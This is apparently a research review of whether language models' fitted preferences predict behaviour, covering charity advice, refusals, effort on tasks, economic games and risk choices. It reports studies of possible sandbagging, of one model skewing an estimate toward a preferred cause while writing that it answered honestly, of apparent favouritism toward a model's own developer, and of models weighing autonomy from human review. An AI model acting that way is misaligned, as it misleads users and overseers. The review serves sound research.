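The ranking predicted recommendations even better than it predicted the model's own ranking of the shorter list. This is not very surprising, because the preference question and the requests for recommendations are nearly the same. The preference question was which organisation has "the most positive impact on the world", and most people would recommend donating to the one they think does the most good. The request to split $100,000 also specified larger sums for the more useful organisations.

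The result shows that all five models will give a user their own judgement of a charity. It doesn't test Järviniemi's example of a model that weighs lives by nationality when it compares charities. Testing that would require charities that differ only in whom they help.

### Refusals to give advice

The models often declined to recommend anything. To get the advice above, the researchers supplied the opening words of a compliant answer or told the model to begin with them. They then repeated the $1,000 question without this help and counted the attempts needed to get a recommendation, up to 100. All five models needed more attempts for organisations they ranked lower.

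The correlations in the table compare totals for whole organisations. Individual refusals were much harder to predict. Depending on the model, the scores of the two organisations explained only 5 to 31 percent of the variation in the number of attempts.

Refusals were most common when both organisations ranked low. For Model C, the researchers' regression implies about nine more attempts than usual if both organisations score one standard deviation below average. It implies about three fewer than usual if one scores a standard deviation above average, whether the other scores a standard deviation above or below. One acceptable option was apparently enough for Model C to answer. A human adviser who disliked both charities might also decline to choose, without wanting to harm either. These refusals probably come from the same judgement as the advice, so they add little independent evidence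 that preferences guide behaviour.

The models' reasons for refusing also varied with the ranking. When models C, D and E refused to choose between organisations, they nearly always called the decision personal if the organisation was in their top quarter. For organisations in the bottom quarter, they gave that reason in only 51 to 61 percent of refusals, and in 27 to 30 percent they wrote that they had to stay neutral.

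### Correct answers for a preferred cause

It's hard to recommend a charity without expressing a view of it, but a model can answer a reading question without considering charities. Each BoolQ prompt asked a yes-or-no question about a short passage. The user said that a correct answer would win them $1,000 in a competition, which they would donate to a named organisation. Each model answered 9,427 questions for each of the 72 organisations.

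Models B and C were more accurate when the money would go to organisations they preferred, but the effect was tiny. Model C's accuracy rose from 88.9 percent for the least preferred organisation to 89.5 percent for the most preferred, a difference of about 64 correct answers. The correlation of 0.64 makes the effect look larger than it is, because it measures how consistently accuracy rises with preference, not by how much. Both models showed the same pattern on another 3,270 questions, so it probably isn't noise. Model D tended to show the opposite pattern, though the result was statistically significant only on the smaller set of questions. Models A and E showed no clear relationship. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect in two of the five models would count as weak evidence.

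Refusals may help explain the small differences in accuracy. Without the supplied opening words, Model C refused more often when the money would go to an organisation it ranked low, and Model D refused less often. Model C was also less accurate when the money would go to those organisations, and Model D was more accurate. A model might answer slightly worse when it has to answer a question it would otherwise decline. In that case, the lower accuracy would be a side effect of the model's tendency to refuse rather than a deliberate attempt to fail.

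The researchers also tried longer tasks that the model completes with software tools. They used 53 research questions from the GAIA benchmark and 16 hacking exercises from the Cybench benchmark. Each model worked for its five most and five least preferred organisations, with five attempts at every task. No model did reliably better for the organisations it preferred.

These tests could only have found a large effect. If about half the attempts succeed and all are independent, a difference would have to be roughly five percentage points on GAIA, or ten on Cybench, to have an 80 percent chance of being detected. Using the same tasks for both groups of organisations would make smaller differences somewhat easier to detect, but an effect as small as Model C's on BoolQ would almost certainly go unnoticed. Slama and colleagues warn that the tests lacked the power to find small effects, and they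 add in the abstract of their revised version, from August 2026, that the experiments don't directly measure sandbagging.

### Writing for a preferred outcome

Zhou and Ackerman gave their seven models tasks with more room for improvement: persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on the causes of technical failures, and translations from Chinese into English. If a text won the competition, a sponsor would fund the promised outcome.

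The researchers wrote the prompts in pairs that were identical except for the outcome. Both outcomes came from the same list, one from the top third of the model's own fitted ranking and the other from the bottom third. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 might write one essay to save 60 giraffes and another on the same topic to save one tarantula. Comparing each model with itself matters because its ranking could be unusual. There were 75 pairs for each combination of model, task and list of outcomes, 8,400 in total.

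Three smaller models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5 mini) judged each pair by majority vote. They saw the task and the two texts, in both orders, but not the promised outcome. The writers had instructions not to mention the competition or the sponsor, so the texts shouldn't have revealed that outcome.

The researchers used the same method to test other changes to the prompt. The table shows how often the text written under the first condition won, excluding ties.

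| Comparison | All tasks | Essays | Grant abstracts | Failure reports | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-utility or low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% |
| Appeal for effort or none | 76.8% | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% |
| Harmful outcome or none | 40.5% | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% |
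| High-utility outcome or a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.3% | 49.2% | 50.7% | 49.0% |

The 95 percent interval for the high-utility texts' win rate runs from 48.7 to 53.6 percent. Preferred outcomes may therefore have a small benefit, but probably less than half the benefit of calling the model "world-class". The judges declared a tie in more than half of the pairs, leaving 3,865 with a winner. If each tie counts as half a win for both sides, the high-utility texts' win rate is about 50.6 percent.

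Zhou and Ackerman add that preferred outcomes had no reliable benefit in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. This is weaker evidence than the overall average, because each combination had about 138 pairs with a winner. After correcting for 28 tests, the high-utility side would have needed to win about 64 percent of those pairs to show a reliable benefit. Even "world-class" passed this test in only ten combinations.

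The high-utility text's win rate didn't clearly rise with the gap in utility. Each additional unit raised it by an estimated 0.7 percentage points, with an interval from −1.8 to 3.2. In the tenth of pairs with the widest gaps, the high-utility texts won 57.3 percent of the time. Ackerman's post *Do LLMs Have Desires?* traces this result to the list of policies, where models seemed to write worse for low-utility policies but no better for high-utility ones.

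### Could the models have written better?

The models probably had room to improve their writing, so an incentive could have had an effect. In the experiment on appeals for effort, both prompts promised to fund healthcare at a children's hospital, and one also told the model to use "the maximum care and effort available". Texts written with the appeal reliably beat those written without it in 25 of the 28 combinations.

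Appeals for effort also made essays about 17 words longer, with rarer words and deeper arguments, while a preferred outcome made them 0.3 words longer. Of the 59 features the researchers tracked, 88 percent moved in the direction the judges liked after an appeal for effort, compared with 53 percent for a preferred outcome, which is about what chance would produce. Grant abstracts written for preferred outcomes were about five words longer, a slight hint of an effect. But none of the differences remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of features.

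Zhou and Ackerman chose these four tasks because appeals for effort improved models' performance on them. Similar appeals hadn't raised scores on GPQA, AIME 2024 or LiveCodeBench, which test science, mathematics and programming. On LiveCodeBench, models solved 57.7 percent of problems for a high-utility outcome, 59.5 percent for a low-utility one and 57.3 percent with no outcome at stake. These similar scores show little about incentives, because telling the models to try harder didn't help either. Results on GAIA and Cybench may have the same limitation, because Slama and colleagues don't report testing appeals for effort on those tasks.

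### Why harmful causes lowered quality

The harmful outcomes were causes that developers have probably trained models to reject, such as research on bioweapons aimed at particular ethnic groups. The models refused some prompts, and the researchers removed those refusals. The remaining texts lost more often than they won against texts for a competition without a sponsor.

The fitted utilities couldn't have predicted this directly, because the surveys included no harmful causes. Extending the trend from the other outcomes wouldn't have worked well either. At 0.7 percentage points per unit of utility, a 9.5-point drop would require the harmful cause to lie almost 14 units below no cause. The highest and lowest outcomes that the paper shows for any one model and list are less than six units apart. This comparison is rough because the trend is imprecise.

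The difference may depend instead on whether the model wants the outcome at all. If extra effort raises the chance of winning by Δp, its expected benefit is

Δp × ( U(outcome funded) − U(nothing funded) ).

The benefit of doing the task well is positive whether the task saves one person or a thousand. DeepSeek V3.2's utility for saving one Hindu is −2.87, but the zero point is arbitrary, and saving one person is presumably still better than saving nobody. If effort has no downside for the model, it should therefore do its best in both cases. If the task is to help build a bioweapon, the benefit is negative and the model should hold back. It might also hold back when asked to support a policy it opposes, which fits the exception Ackerman found.

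A model that acts on its preferences could therefore write equally well for most high- and low-utility outcomes. But this explanation conflicts with the finding that appeals for effort improved the writing. If the model wants the children's hospital to get the money and loses nothing by trying harder, it should already be doing its best, and an appeal shouldn't help. Models also wrote no better for high-utility outcomes than for a competition with no stated outcome, even when success would save 1,000 lives.

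A simpler explanation is safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests and may also make them write less when they don't quite refuse. Essays for harmful causes were about 15 words shorter, and grant abstracts were 20 words shorter. A researcher could test this explanation with bad outcomes that developers are unlikely to train against, such as a sponsor closing a popular library. If models wrote worse in those cases too, their preferences would probably affect their writing beyond the cases that safety training covers.

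### Other readings of the null result

The models may not have believed that the sponsor existed. When a commenter raised this, Ackerman replied that harmful causes had changed the models' work within the same kind of competition. But a mention of bioweapons could make a model cautious even in a story it treats as fiction. The change therefore shows that the models responded to the sponsor's cause, not that they believed the promise.

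Ackerman's other reply is more convincing. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 graded the reasoning that models produced before writing, and judged that the models rarely expressed suspicion and much more often seemed to take the offer seriously. Offering preferred outcomes still didn't improve the essays, so having no chance to think about the offer can't be the whole explanation. However, Ackerman reports this test only for essays, and a model could doubt the offer without writing that down.

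Another possibility is that developers have trained models to do good work whatever the stakes. The appeals for effort show that the models don't always do their best, but training may have taught them to write to a normal standard unless the user asks for more. Slama and colleagues suggest comparing models with different amounts of training in helpfulness. If preferences affected quality more in models with less of this training, the training would be the likely reason for the null result.

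A model might also care about the outcomes but care more about helping the user. The surveys didn't include outcomes such as "the user gets a good essay", so we don't know where helpfulness would rank. The controls don't settle this. The results for harmful causes suggest only that helpfulness has limits, and the results for appeals for effort show that the models didn't treat every request as a reason to write their best.

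Researchers could test this explanation by asking for two essays with a shared word limit and attaching a different outcome to each. Helpfulness would give the model no reason to favour either essay, so a preference between the outcomes could affect how it divides the words. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, by contrast, writing less well for the tarantula would also mean giving the user a worse essay.

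Human writers would also provide a useful comparison. A professional translator might work equally carefully for two clients who plan to donate to different charities, and we wouldn't conclude that the translator has no preference between the charities. Ackerman agrees that human data would help, but says the project couldn't afford to collect it.

Still, none of these explanations makes the null result evidence that fitted utilities motivate better work. Zhou and Ackerman tested that prediction under conditions where other prompts did change quality, and it failed. But their conclusion that seemingly misaligned preferences are "likely not a safety concern" goes beyond this evidence. A preference could affect recommendations or refusals without making a model write better. They also didn't test the most capable models available.

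### Choosing between answers and improving them

*Value Leakage* finds effects on some other kinds of answer, including in newer frontier models. In the experiment closest to a test of fitted utilities, the researchers asked models how much they liked various leisure activities. In separate conversations, they asked the models to choose randomly between two activities for a user who couldn't decide. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models tended to pick the activity they had said they preferred, even when they had access to a clock they could have used to choose randomly.

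This is better evidence of transfer than donation advice, because the user wanted a random choice rather than the model's opinion. The models' preferences affected which answer they gave, but the same models might still give excellent help with either activity.

Estimates can shift in a similar way. In one test, the user asked how many spots all living giraffes have in total, and said that an answer above some threshold would lead to a donation to a good cause, while a lower one would help a bad cause. Other prompts reversed this. Most models showed some bias towards the answer that helped the better cause. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 reduced its estimate from 54 million to 36 million, below the threshold of 40 million, while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that it was giving an honest answer.

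A commenter on *Value Leakage* objected that the model might be trying to please the user, who presumably wants the good cause to win. The researchers replied that they had also tested a version in which the estimate decided whether the user or a friend would pick the charity. Claude models favoured the user there too, but the effect was smaller than with good and bad causes. Trying to please the user may therefore explain part of the bias, but it doesn't easily explain the leisure choices, because those users gave no sign of which activity they wanted.

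The evidence for preferences between companies is more disputed. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user planned to invest in Anthropic, its developer, than when the user planned to invest in OpenAI. The commenter reanalysed the data and found that the gap varied by a factor of about five across three wordings. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, also gave the lowest probability for Anthropic. The researchers responded that Gemini's reasoning about the particular companies explained its result but not Claude's, and that Claude also favoured Anthropic in less ambiguous tests. They agreed that more wordings would have improved the test.

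Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, report a connection between preferences and quality that seems to conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's result. They asked five older models, including GPT-4o, how motivated they were to do various tasks. The ratings correlated with the quality of the work, as judged by another language model, at 0.33 to 0.41. But the tasks themselves also differed. For example, repetitive tasks such as counting to one billion received low ratings, and no model could finish that count. Ackerman suggests that a model's rating may partly be a prediction of how well it will do.

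Their experiments with rewards and discouragement avoid that problem by keeping the task the same. Promising the model $1,000 made it more likely to choose a task, but rewards and other encouragement had uneven effects on the quality of its work. Calling a task meaningless reliably made the work worse. Zhou and Ackerman's models also did worse when the work served harmful causes, but no better when it served causes they preferred. Negative prompts may give a model a reason to write less, but a promised reward doesn't tell it how to write better.

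Preferences may therefore matter most when they can decide between answers the model would readily give. Picking one charity over another requires no extra skill, and neither does raising or lowering an uncertain estimate. A better essay requires many improvements, and a preference for the sponsor's cause doesn't indicate what they should be. The tiny differences on BoolQ would fit this explanation if preferences affected only a few questions that the model was unsure about. Slama and colleagues make the related suggestion that the preferences they measured are probably associations learned from training data rather than goals the models pursue.

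An agent also makes choices during a long task, such as whether to try again after an error. Its preferences could affect how long it persists even if they don't improve each step. In the donation experiment in *Value Leakage*, persistence depended on the recipient, but that experiment was only exploratory. To test whether fitted utilities predict persistence, researchers would need to fit utilities to a model's choices among many recipients, then check whether those utilities predict how often it gives up on a payment to each one.

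## Strategic games and risky choices

A utility function with a weight for each feature of an outcome can, like a probe, assign utilities to outcomes that no earlier question mentioned. In games and gambles, a few weights may be enough because the outcomes are mostly amounts of money or tokens.

### A few weights instead of one number per outcome

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, describe each outcome of a two-player game by the language model's own earnings X, its partner's earnings Y and an environmental benefit E. The utility is

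U = ( w[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE ) / 10.

Here w is the weight on money, a is the share of that weight on the partner's earnings, q is the weight on inequality, and e is the weight on the environment. A negative q means inequality raises the model's utility. Dividing by 10 only sets the scale, because each player gets 10 tokens per round.

Suppose w is 0.8, a is 0.25, q is 0 and e is 0.2. A token for the model counts for 0.6, while a token for the partner and a unit of environmental benefit each count for 0.2. The model should give up one of its own tokens if doing so gives the partner more than three. The researchers require w, e and the size of q to add up to 1, so only three of the four numbers are free.

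Because the function has only a few weights, it leaves out every motive they don't represent. If a language model repays a partner's generosity, for example, the fit can only capture this by adjusting those weights.

Abels and colleagues used three games:

- In the public goods game, contributing a token costs the contributor part of it but raises the two players' combined earnings, unless the scenario pays the players at very different rates.
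- In the collective-risk dilemma, both players may lose some of the tokens they kept if their joint contributions fall below a threshold.
- In the common-pool resource dilemma, both players draw on a shared stock, which regrows but collapses if they take too much.

Choices also affect the environment, but these effects never change anyone's earnings. In some public goods scenarios, contributing harms the environment, so concern for the partner and concern for the environment favour opposite choices.

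Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B each played 500 scenarios per game, with each scenario lasting one to five rounds. The partner followed a simple rule, which the prompt stated, such as copying the model's last contribution. The researchers ran all the scenarios with 24 persona profiles, which specified what the model should care about, and once more without a persona as a control.

The models also completed 15 preference-elicitation instruments, ten from experiments with people and five new ones. In some, the model divided tokens between itself and a passive recipient. In others, it chose between taking tokens for itself and paying to retire carbon emission permits. The same utility function applies to these choices, so the researchers could compare the weights directly.

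### From utilities to moves

A utility function alone doesn't predict a move in a game, because a player can misjudge the consequences or choose carelessly. The Preference-Behavior Model of Abels and colleagues therefore adds five parameters that describe how a language model turns its preferences into moves.

A model might play a public goods game in which each contributed token returns 0.6 tokens to the contributor and gives the other player 0.8. In this example, two rounds remain, the other player copies the model's last contribution, and the model's utility depends only on its own earnings.

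1. **Discounting.** Contributing all 10 tokens costs the model 4 tokens now, or 0.4 units of utility. It gains 8 tokens in the next round, when the partner copies it. The value of contributing 10 instead of nothing is −0.4 + 0.8δ, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. Contributing pays if δ is above 0.5. With more rounds, the calculation assumes the best possible play in all later ones.
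2. **Planning.** With probability ω, the model considers only the current round. It then sees the loss of 0.4 and contributes nothing.
3. **Precision.** The probability of each move is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the value of the move. If β is 0, all moves are equally likely. If β is large, the model nearly always makes the best one.
4. **Repetition.** A bonus b is added to βQ for the move the model made in the previous round.
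5. **Lapses.** With probability ε, the model picks one of the 11 possible contributions at random.

Together, these give

P(move) = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)P(full planning) + ωP(one step)] + ε/11,

where the two probabilities inside the brackets already include precision and repetition.

The researchers estimated the preference weights and the five decision parameters together by finding combinations that made the observed moves likely. They started by assuming that play is close to optimal, so the fit attributes a move to error only if the data support it.

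### One contribution, two explanations

In the second and last round of the example, the partner will contribute 10 tokens because the model did so in the first. The table shows what each player earns in this round.

| Model contributes | Model earns | Partner earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| 10 | 14 | 14 | 28 |

A model that weights both players' payoffs equally (w = 1, a = 0.5) gets a utility of 1.2 from contributing nothing and 1.4 from contributing 10. A model that weights only its own payoff gets 1.8 from contributing nothing and 1.4 from contributing 10. Contributing 10 therefore looks like concern for the partner.

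But a selfish model could make the same contribution through a planning error. If it failed to account for this being the last round, it would choose as if the partner would copy it once more and return 8 tokens for the 4 it gives up.

The Preference-Behavior Model has no parameter for miscounting the rounds, so when it is fitted, the error must be absorbed by other parameters, such as those for repetition or altruism. Suppose for simplicity that 0 and 10 are the only options. The predicted probability of contributing 10 is 73 percent both when a is 0.5, β is 5 and b is 0, and when a is 0, β is 10 and b is 5. We therefore couldn't determine, even from a thousand repetitions of this decision, whether the language model is generous or just repeating its earlier choice.

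A game with only one round distinguishes the generous model from the selfish one. With no earlier move to repeat, the generous model still contributes 73 percent of the time and the selfish one only 2 percent. Abels and colleagues therefore varied the number of rounds, the partner's rule and the returns widely.

### Results in new scenarios and new games

To test predictions within a game, the researchers fitted the Preference-Behavior Model to three quarters of the scenarios and predicted moves in the rest. They compared it with simpler versions. One assumed perfect planning and used the persona's instructed weights. Another kept the instructed weights but fitted the decision parameters, and a third fitted the weights but assumed nearly perfect play. The full model generally predicted moves better than all of them, so fitting both the weights and the decision parameters improves predictions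 within a game.

They then applied the parameters from one game to another without refitting. The table compares these predictions with those of a perfect planner that follows the persona's instructions.

| Measure | Result for the transferred parameters |
|---|---|
| Share of moves predicted correctly | Better in most cases, including every transfer to the collective-risk dilemma. Slightly worse for Qwen in transfers to the common-pool game, and for Muse from the common-pool game to the public goods game |
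| Log loss | Better in every case |
| Ranked probability score, which gives credit for near misses | Better in every case |
| Calibration | Better except from the common-pool game to the public goods game |
| Average payoffs and environmental effects | Mixed |

For all three language models, the collective-risk dilemma was the best source of predictions for both other games. Abels and colleagues suggest that it resembles both, since contributing has an immediate cost, as in the public goods game, and can prevent a shared loss, as in the common-pool game.

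The elicitation instruments did worse. In these tasks, all three models without a persona gave about equal weight to their own money and the recipient's, and a high weight to the environment. But in every game, their estimated altruism was close to zero, and they gave the environment much less weight. The researchers used the elicited weights to predict the outcomes of each game's final round, where planning ahead no longer matters. The models consistently earned more for themselves than predicted. Muse and Qwen did so most clearly in the public goods game, where they left their partners with little.

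A model could show this gap without being inconsistent. The recipient in the elicitation tasks is passive, while the partner in the games follows a rule that the model has been shown, and a model could reasonably put less weight on tokens that go to a scripted partner. Giving the passive recipient the same description as the partner would test this explanation.

The two transfer results also aren't directly comparable. Elicitation failed to predict average outcomes in the control condition, whereas the scores for transfer between games average over 23 personas with specific instructions. The elicited weights do contain some information about the personas' play, since they correlated with the weights estimated from games. These correlations were usually weaker than those between weights from different games, especially for money and the environment. A fair comparison would use both kinds of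 weights to predict the same moves by the same personas, and then repeat the test without personas.

### How much of the transfer comes from preferences

Abels and colleagues always transferred the preference weights and the decision parameters together, so their scores don't show how much each contributed, though some of the measures offer limited evidence about this.

Most of the improvement in log loss probably comes from the decision parameters. The perfect planner gives almost no probability to any move except the best one, so every unexpected move greatly increases its log loss. A modest amount of randomness would remove much of this penalty, even with the wrong preferences. The researchers attribute the size of the improvement mainly to this weakness of the benchmark.

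The share of moves predicted correctly is more informative. Precision and lapses affect how likely the favourite move is, but not which move is the favourite, so any gain in accuracy must involve the preference weights, discounting, planning or repetition. Of these, only the weights have an effect in single-round games, so reporting accuracy separately for those games would isolate the contribution of preferences. Researchers could also transfer only the weights and refit the decision parameters in the new game, then do the reverse.

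The estimated weights carry over between games to some extent. Weights estimated in one game correlated with those from another about as strongly as the instructed weights did, and sometimes more strongly. But the personas are extreme, and one that cares only about money is easy to tell from one that cares only about the environment. The correlations may also reflect the instructions more than the model. Smaller differences were harder to recover. Personas with instructed money weights of 1/3 and 1/2 had average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48 in the games.

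Preferences and errors can get mixed up. For example, one persona was instructed to care only about the environment, so its environmental weight should be 1.

| Setting | Estimated environmental weight | Correlation of instructed and estimated weights, all personas |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Collective-risk dilemma | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Common-pool resource dilemma | 0.42 | 0.87 |
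| Elicitation instruments | 0.95 | 0.83 |

The models may have followed this instruction less closely in the common-pool game, or they may have followed it but misjudged how their extraction would affect the stock. In the second case, poor planning would appear in the fit as weaker concern. Abels and colleagues caution that estimating both kinds of parameter together doesn't establish a unique way to separate them. The transfer results are therefore good evidence that a pattern of play carries over between similar games, but weaker evidence that preferences do. The results also come from three mid-sized models and short games with one wording each, against partners whose rules were known.

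These disclosed rules also remove the complication of a model's beliefs about the other player. In most real interactions, a model that keeps its tokens might be selfish or might expect its partner to be selfish. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) estimates what 20 models expect of other players and uses these expectations to predict the models' choices in a trust game. Combining such estimates with preference weights would allow us to predict how a model plays with unfamiliar partners.

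### Gambles and sure amounts

Risky choices involve no other player and can be modeled with even fewer parameters. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The sure amount at which a model switches from gambling to accepting is its certainty equivalent. The gamble pays 10 tokens on average, so a lower certainty equivalent indicates risk aversion. A model that gambles when offered a sure 9 but accepts a sure 10 has a certainty equivalent of about 9.5, which is close enough to 10 to count as risk-neutral.

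Predicting choices in the 2025 lottery test required fitted utilities for the prizes. Here the prizes are numbers, so one can predict a choice without fitting utilities, by assuming that the model picks the option with the higher expected value. A fitted risk preference is useful only if it predicts choices better than that assumption does.

The researchers first checked whether irrelevant changes affected the certainty equivalent. They reworded the question in 37 ways, added 31 different sentences that shouldn't matter, and changed the order of the options and the answer format. The certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 moved by less than 0.2 tokens, leaving aside the most variable fifth of the wordings. That of Claude Opus 5 moved by 0.4 to 1.5 tokens, depending on the kind of change. (The paper's text describes Opus 5 as more stable than the others, but its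 numbers show the opposite.)

Larger changes affected more models:

- **Stakes.** As the average payoff rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from risk neutral to giving up about 8 percent of the expected value for certainty. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure rose from 10 to 24 percent.
- **Who benefits.** Kimi K3's certainty equivalent was 9.6 tokens when it chose for itself and 7.8 when it chose for a person. GPT-5.6 Sol's was 9.5 in both cases.
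- **Consequences.** The researchers told models that the tokens would determine, for example, how many extra processor cores they received. Of 20 reliable effects of such additions, 18 were towards caution.

A prediction based on small bets would therefore fail for large ones, but one utility function might still cover both. Someone with $6 million and a logarithmic utility of wealth would be nearly neutral about a $10 gamble of this kind and would give up 8 percent at $10 million, like GPT-5.6 Sol. At $100,000, the same person would give up only about 0.2 percent. Researchers could fit such a curve to the smaller stakes and test it on the larger ones.

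### Why newer models are more consistent

Mikaelson and colleagues also wrote 13 realistic scenarios, such as choosing a fund for teachers' pensions or a crop variety for farmers. For each model, they measured choices between bare numbers, then checked whether those choices predicted the model's certainty equivalents in the scenarios and in eight versions of the token game. The table shows the number of these 21 situations in which context clearly shifted the result.

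| Older model | Situations | Newer model | Situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | Claude Sonnet 5 | At most 1 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 |

The transfer from abstract gambles to detailed stories succeeds, but it is easy to achieve. The four newer models stay close to risk neutrality, so a rule of choosing the higher expected value would predict most of their choices without any fitting. The exception was the pension fund story, which made them more cautious.

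The researchers suggest that newer models are more consistent because they calculate the expected value and act on it. A calculation gives the same answer however the question is worded. This fits the finding that older OpenAI models were closer to risk-neutral when they reasoned before answering or saw all the sure amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier. Among full-size OpenAI models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

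Older models could usually calculate expected values too. The researchers examined 13,538 replies in which a model chose the option with the lower expected value. Most models had stated an expected value in at least 93 percent of these replies, and the stated value was rarely wrong. Several older models had more often chosen based on the scenario despite the expected value. Newer models tend to ignore the scenario. Among GPT replies that followed the expected value, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35 percent for GPT-4o to 93 percent for GPT-5.6.

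Models can also choose consistently by rules other than expected value. In scenarios where a bad result had a definite consequence, such as a bridge closing, models were cautious, but rewording moved their certainty equivalents by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the scenario left the harm vague, rewording moved them by 0.15 to 0.24. Models seem to be consistent when a situation leads them to settle on one rule, whichever rule it is. The evidence from their written reasoning is tentative, though, because the reasons a model gives may not have caused its choice.

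Claude Opus 5 is harder to predict. Context made it more cautious in nine of the 13 scenarios, most of all when its own autonomy, influence or resources were at stake. In one scenario, it could choose a guaranteed 14 of every 100 decisions made without human review, or a gamble with an even chance of 80 or 10. It chose the guaranteed 14 and wrote that it doesn't value independent decisions for their own sake. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the gamble even over a guaranteed 34.

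Opus 5's choice here is extremely risk-averse if the model prefers more autonomy, but if it sees no benefit in autonomy, the choice isn't evidence of its attitude to risk. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate risk attitudes from how much a model values the prize. Asking models to choose between two guaranteed levels of autonomy would help distinguish them, because that choice involves no risk.

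Claude Opus 5.5 refused too often for its choices to be analysed. It refused every question about tokens for itself. In the autonomy scenario, it refused 89 percent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 percent when the sure option came first. The researchers attribute the refusals to a safety filter that returns no explanation, so the refusals may not reflect the model's preferences. Even so, a utility function that predicts only which option a model picks would be of little use when the model usually refuses to choose.

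### The same model in different tasks

Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what models do as agents. A few studies test risk preferences in richer tasks. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) had six models steer a simulated drone, assess patients in an emergency department and manage investments. In each task, a model first rated the danger and then chose one of five actions, from cautious to aggressive, so the researchers could tell whether it was willing to take risks or had underestimated them.

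Five of the six models kept the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks. This is unlikely to be due to chance, because three random rankings of five models would all match only once in 14,400 times. Allowing for the choice of which of the six models to leave out raises that probability to at most 1 in 2,400.

They left out Grok 4, which was the most cautious model with patients and investments but the most aggressive with the drone. Choosing a careful drone pilot based on the first two tasks would therefore have meant choosing the most aggressive one. A model's record in one task helps to predict whether it will be bolder than another model in a different task, but it doesn't reliably predict how strongly the model will react to rising danger.

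*Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how six models played poker against copies of themselves, then mixed the models at one table. It concludes that each model has a stable risk profile, although the results changed with the opponents. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 81 percent of the hands it entered against its copies and 52 percent in mixed play. Its win rates imply that it entered about 21 percent of hands against its copies and 16 percent in mixed play, a much smaller change. Playing new opponents is also a milder test of stability than a new task would be.

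None of these experiments tests whether a risk parameter fitted in one task predicts individual choices in another. Buchanan and Foster, who estimated such a parameter from choices between investments, say the next question is whether it persists in other economic settings. Sun and colleagues' three tasks would suit such a test because they all use the same five-point scale of caution.

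## What a good fit shows about goals

Some researchers think language models only parrot opinions from their training data. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A large model's answers to thousands of forced choices fit one utility function, which also predicts pairs left out of the fitting.
2. Parroted opinions would be haphazard and wouldn't fit one function, so something must organise the answers.
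3. Probes can read the utilities from the model's internal activity, so whatever organises the answers is inside the model.
4. The utilities have the structure we'd expect from an agent that maximises expected utility, both for lotteries and for means and ends.
5. Models tend to name their highest-utility option in free answers, so they use the utilities to decide.
6. Models therefore have values, which could guide what they do as agents.

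Step 1 is well supported, at least for new pairs of familiar outcomes. Steps 3 to 5 have some support, but earlier sections described gaps in the evidence. The probes may have memorised the utilities, a preference for whatever sounds good could explain the results on means and ends, and fame could explain many of the free answers.

Step 2 is the weakest. Suppose a model always picks the outcome that most writers would call better. All its answers are copied, but they form a consistent ranking wherever the writers' opinions do. A single ranking also predicts some models' answers about which of two cities has more people, and we wouldn't conclude from this that those models want cities to grow. Consistent answers probably have a common source, but their consistency isn't enough to identify it.

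Step 6 moves from answers to actions, and how far it moves depends on what we mean by having values.

### Ranking, choosing, trying and pursuing

The table separates four claims, from the least to the most demanding.

| Claim | Human example | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives a consistent ranking when asked | A judge ranks the dogs at a show | Strong |
| It tends to choose what it ranks highly | A diner orders the dish they said they liked | Strong for charity recommendations, thin for most other choices |
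| It tries harder for what it ranks highly | A runner trains more for the race they most want to win | Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable effect on writing |
| It pursues the same goal in different contexts | A campaigner works for a cause at home, in the office and on holiday | Little direct evidence |

A judge at a dog show can rank a hundred dogs consistently without wanting to own any of them, so evidence for one claim does not by itself support the claims below it. Mazeika and colleagues' survey directly supports only the first claim.

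If a model pursues a goal across contexts, that goal should at least keep its rank when the context changes. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested this with five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked each model to choose between every pair of 50 outcomes, either in a plain question or as part of a writing task: a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video blog script. The model could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing.

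The rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96. Utilities fitted in one context would mispredict about 9 percent of the pairs in another, according to the formula used earlier for reworded surveys. The average outcome moved by 2.5 places out of 50, and about 61 percent of outcomes changed rank by more than chance would explain between at least two contexts. The model chooses saving a life over receiving money in every context, but its choice between saving two different lives may depend on what it is writing.

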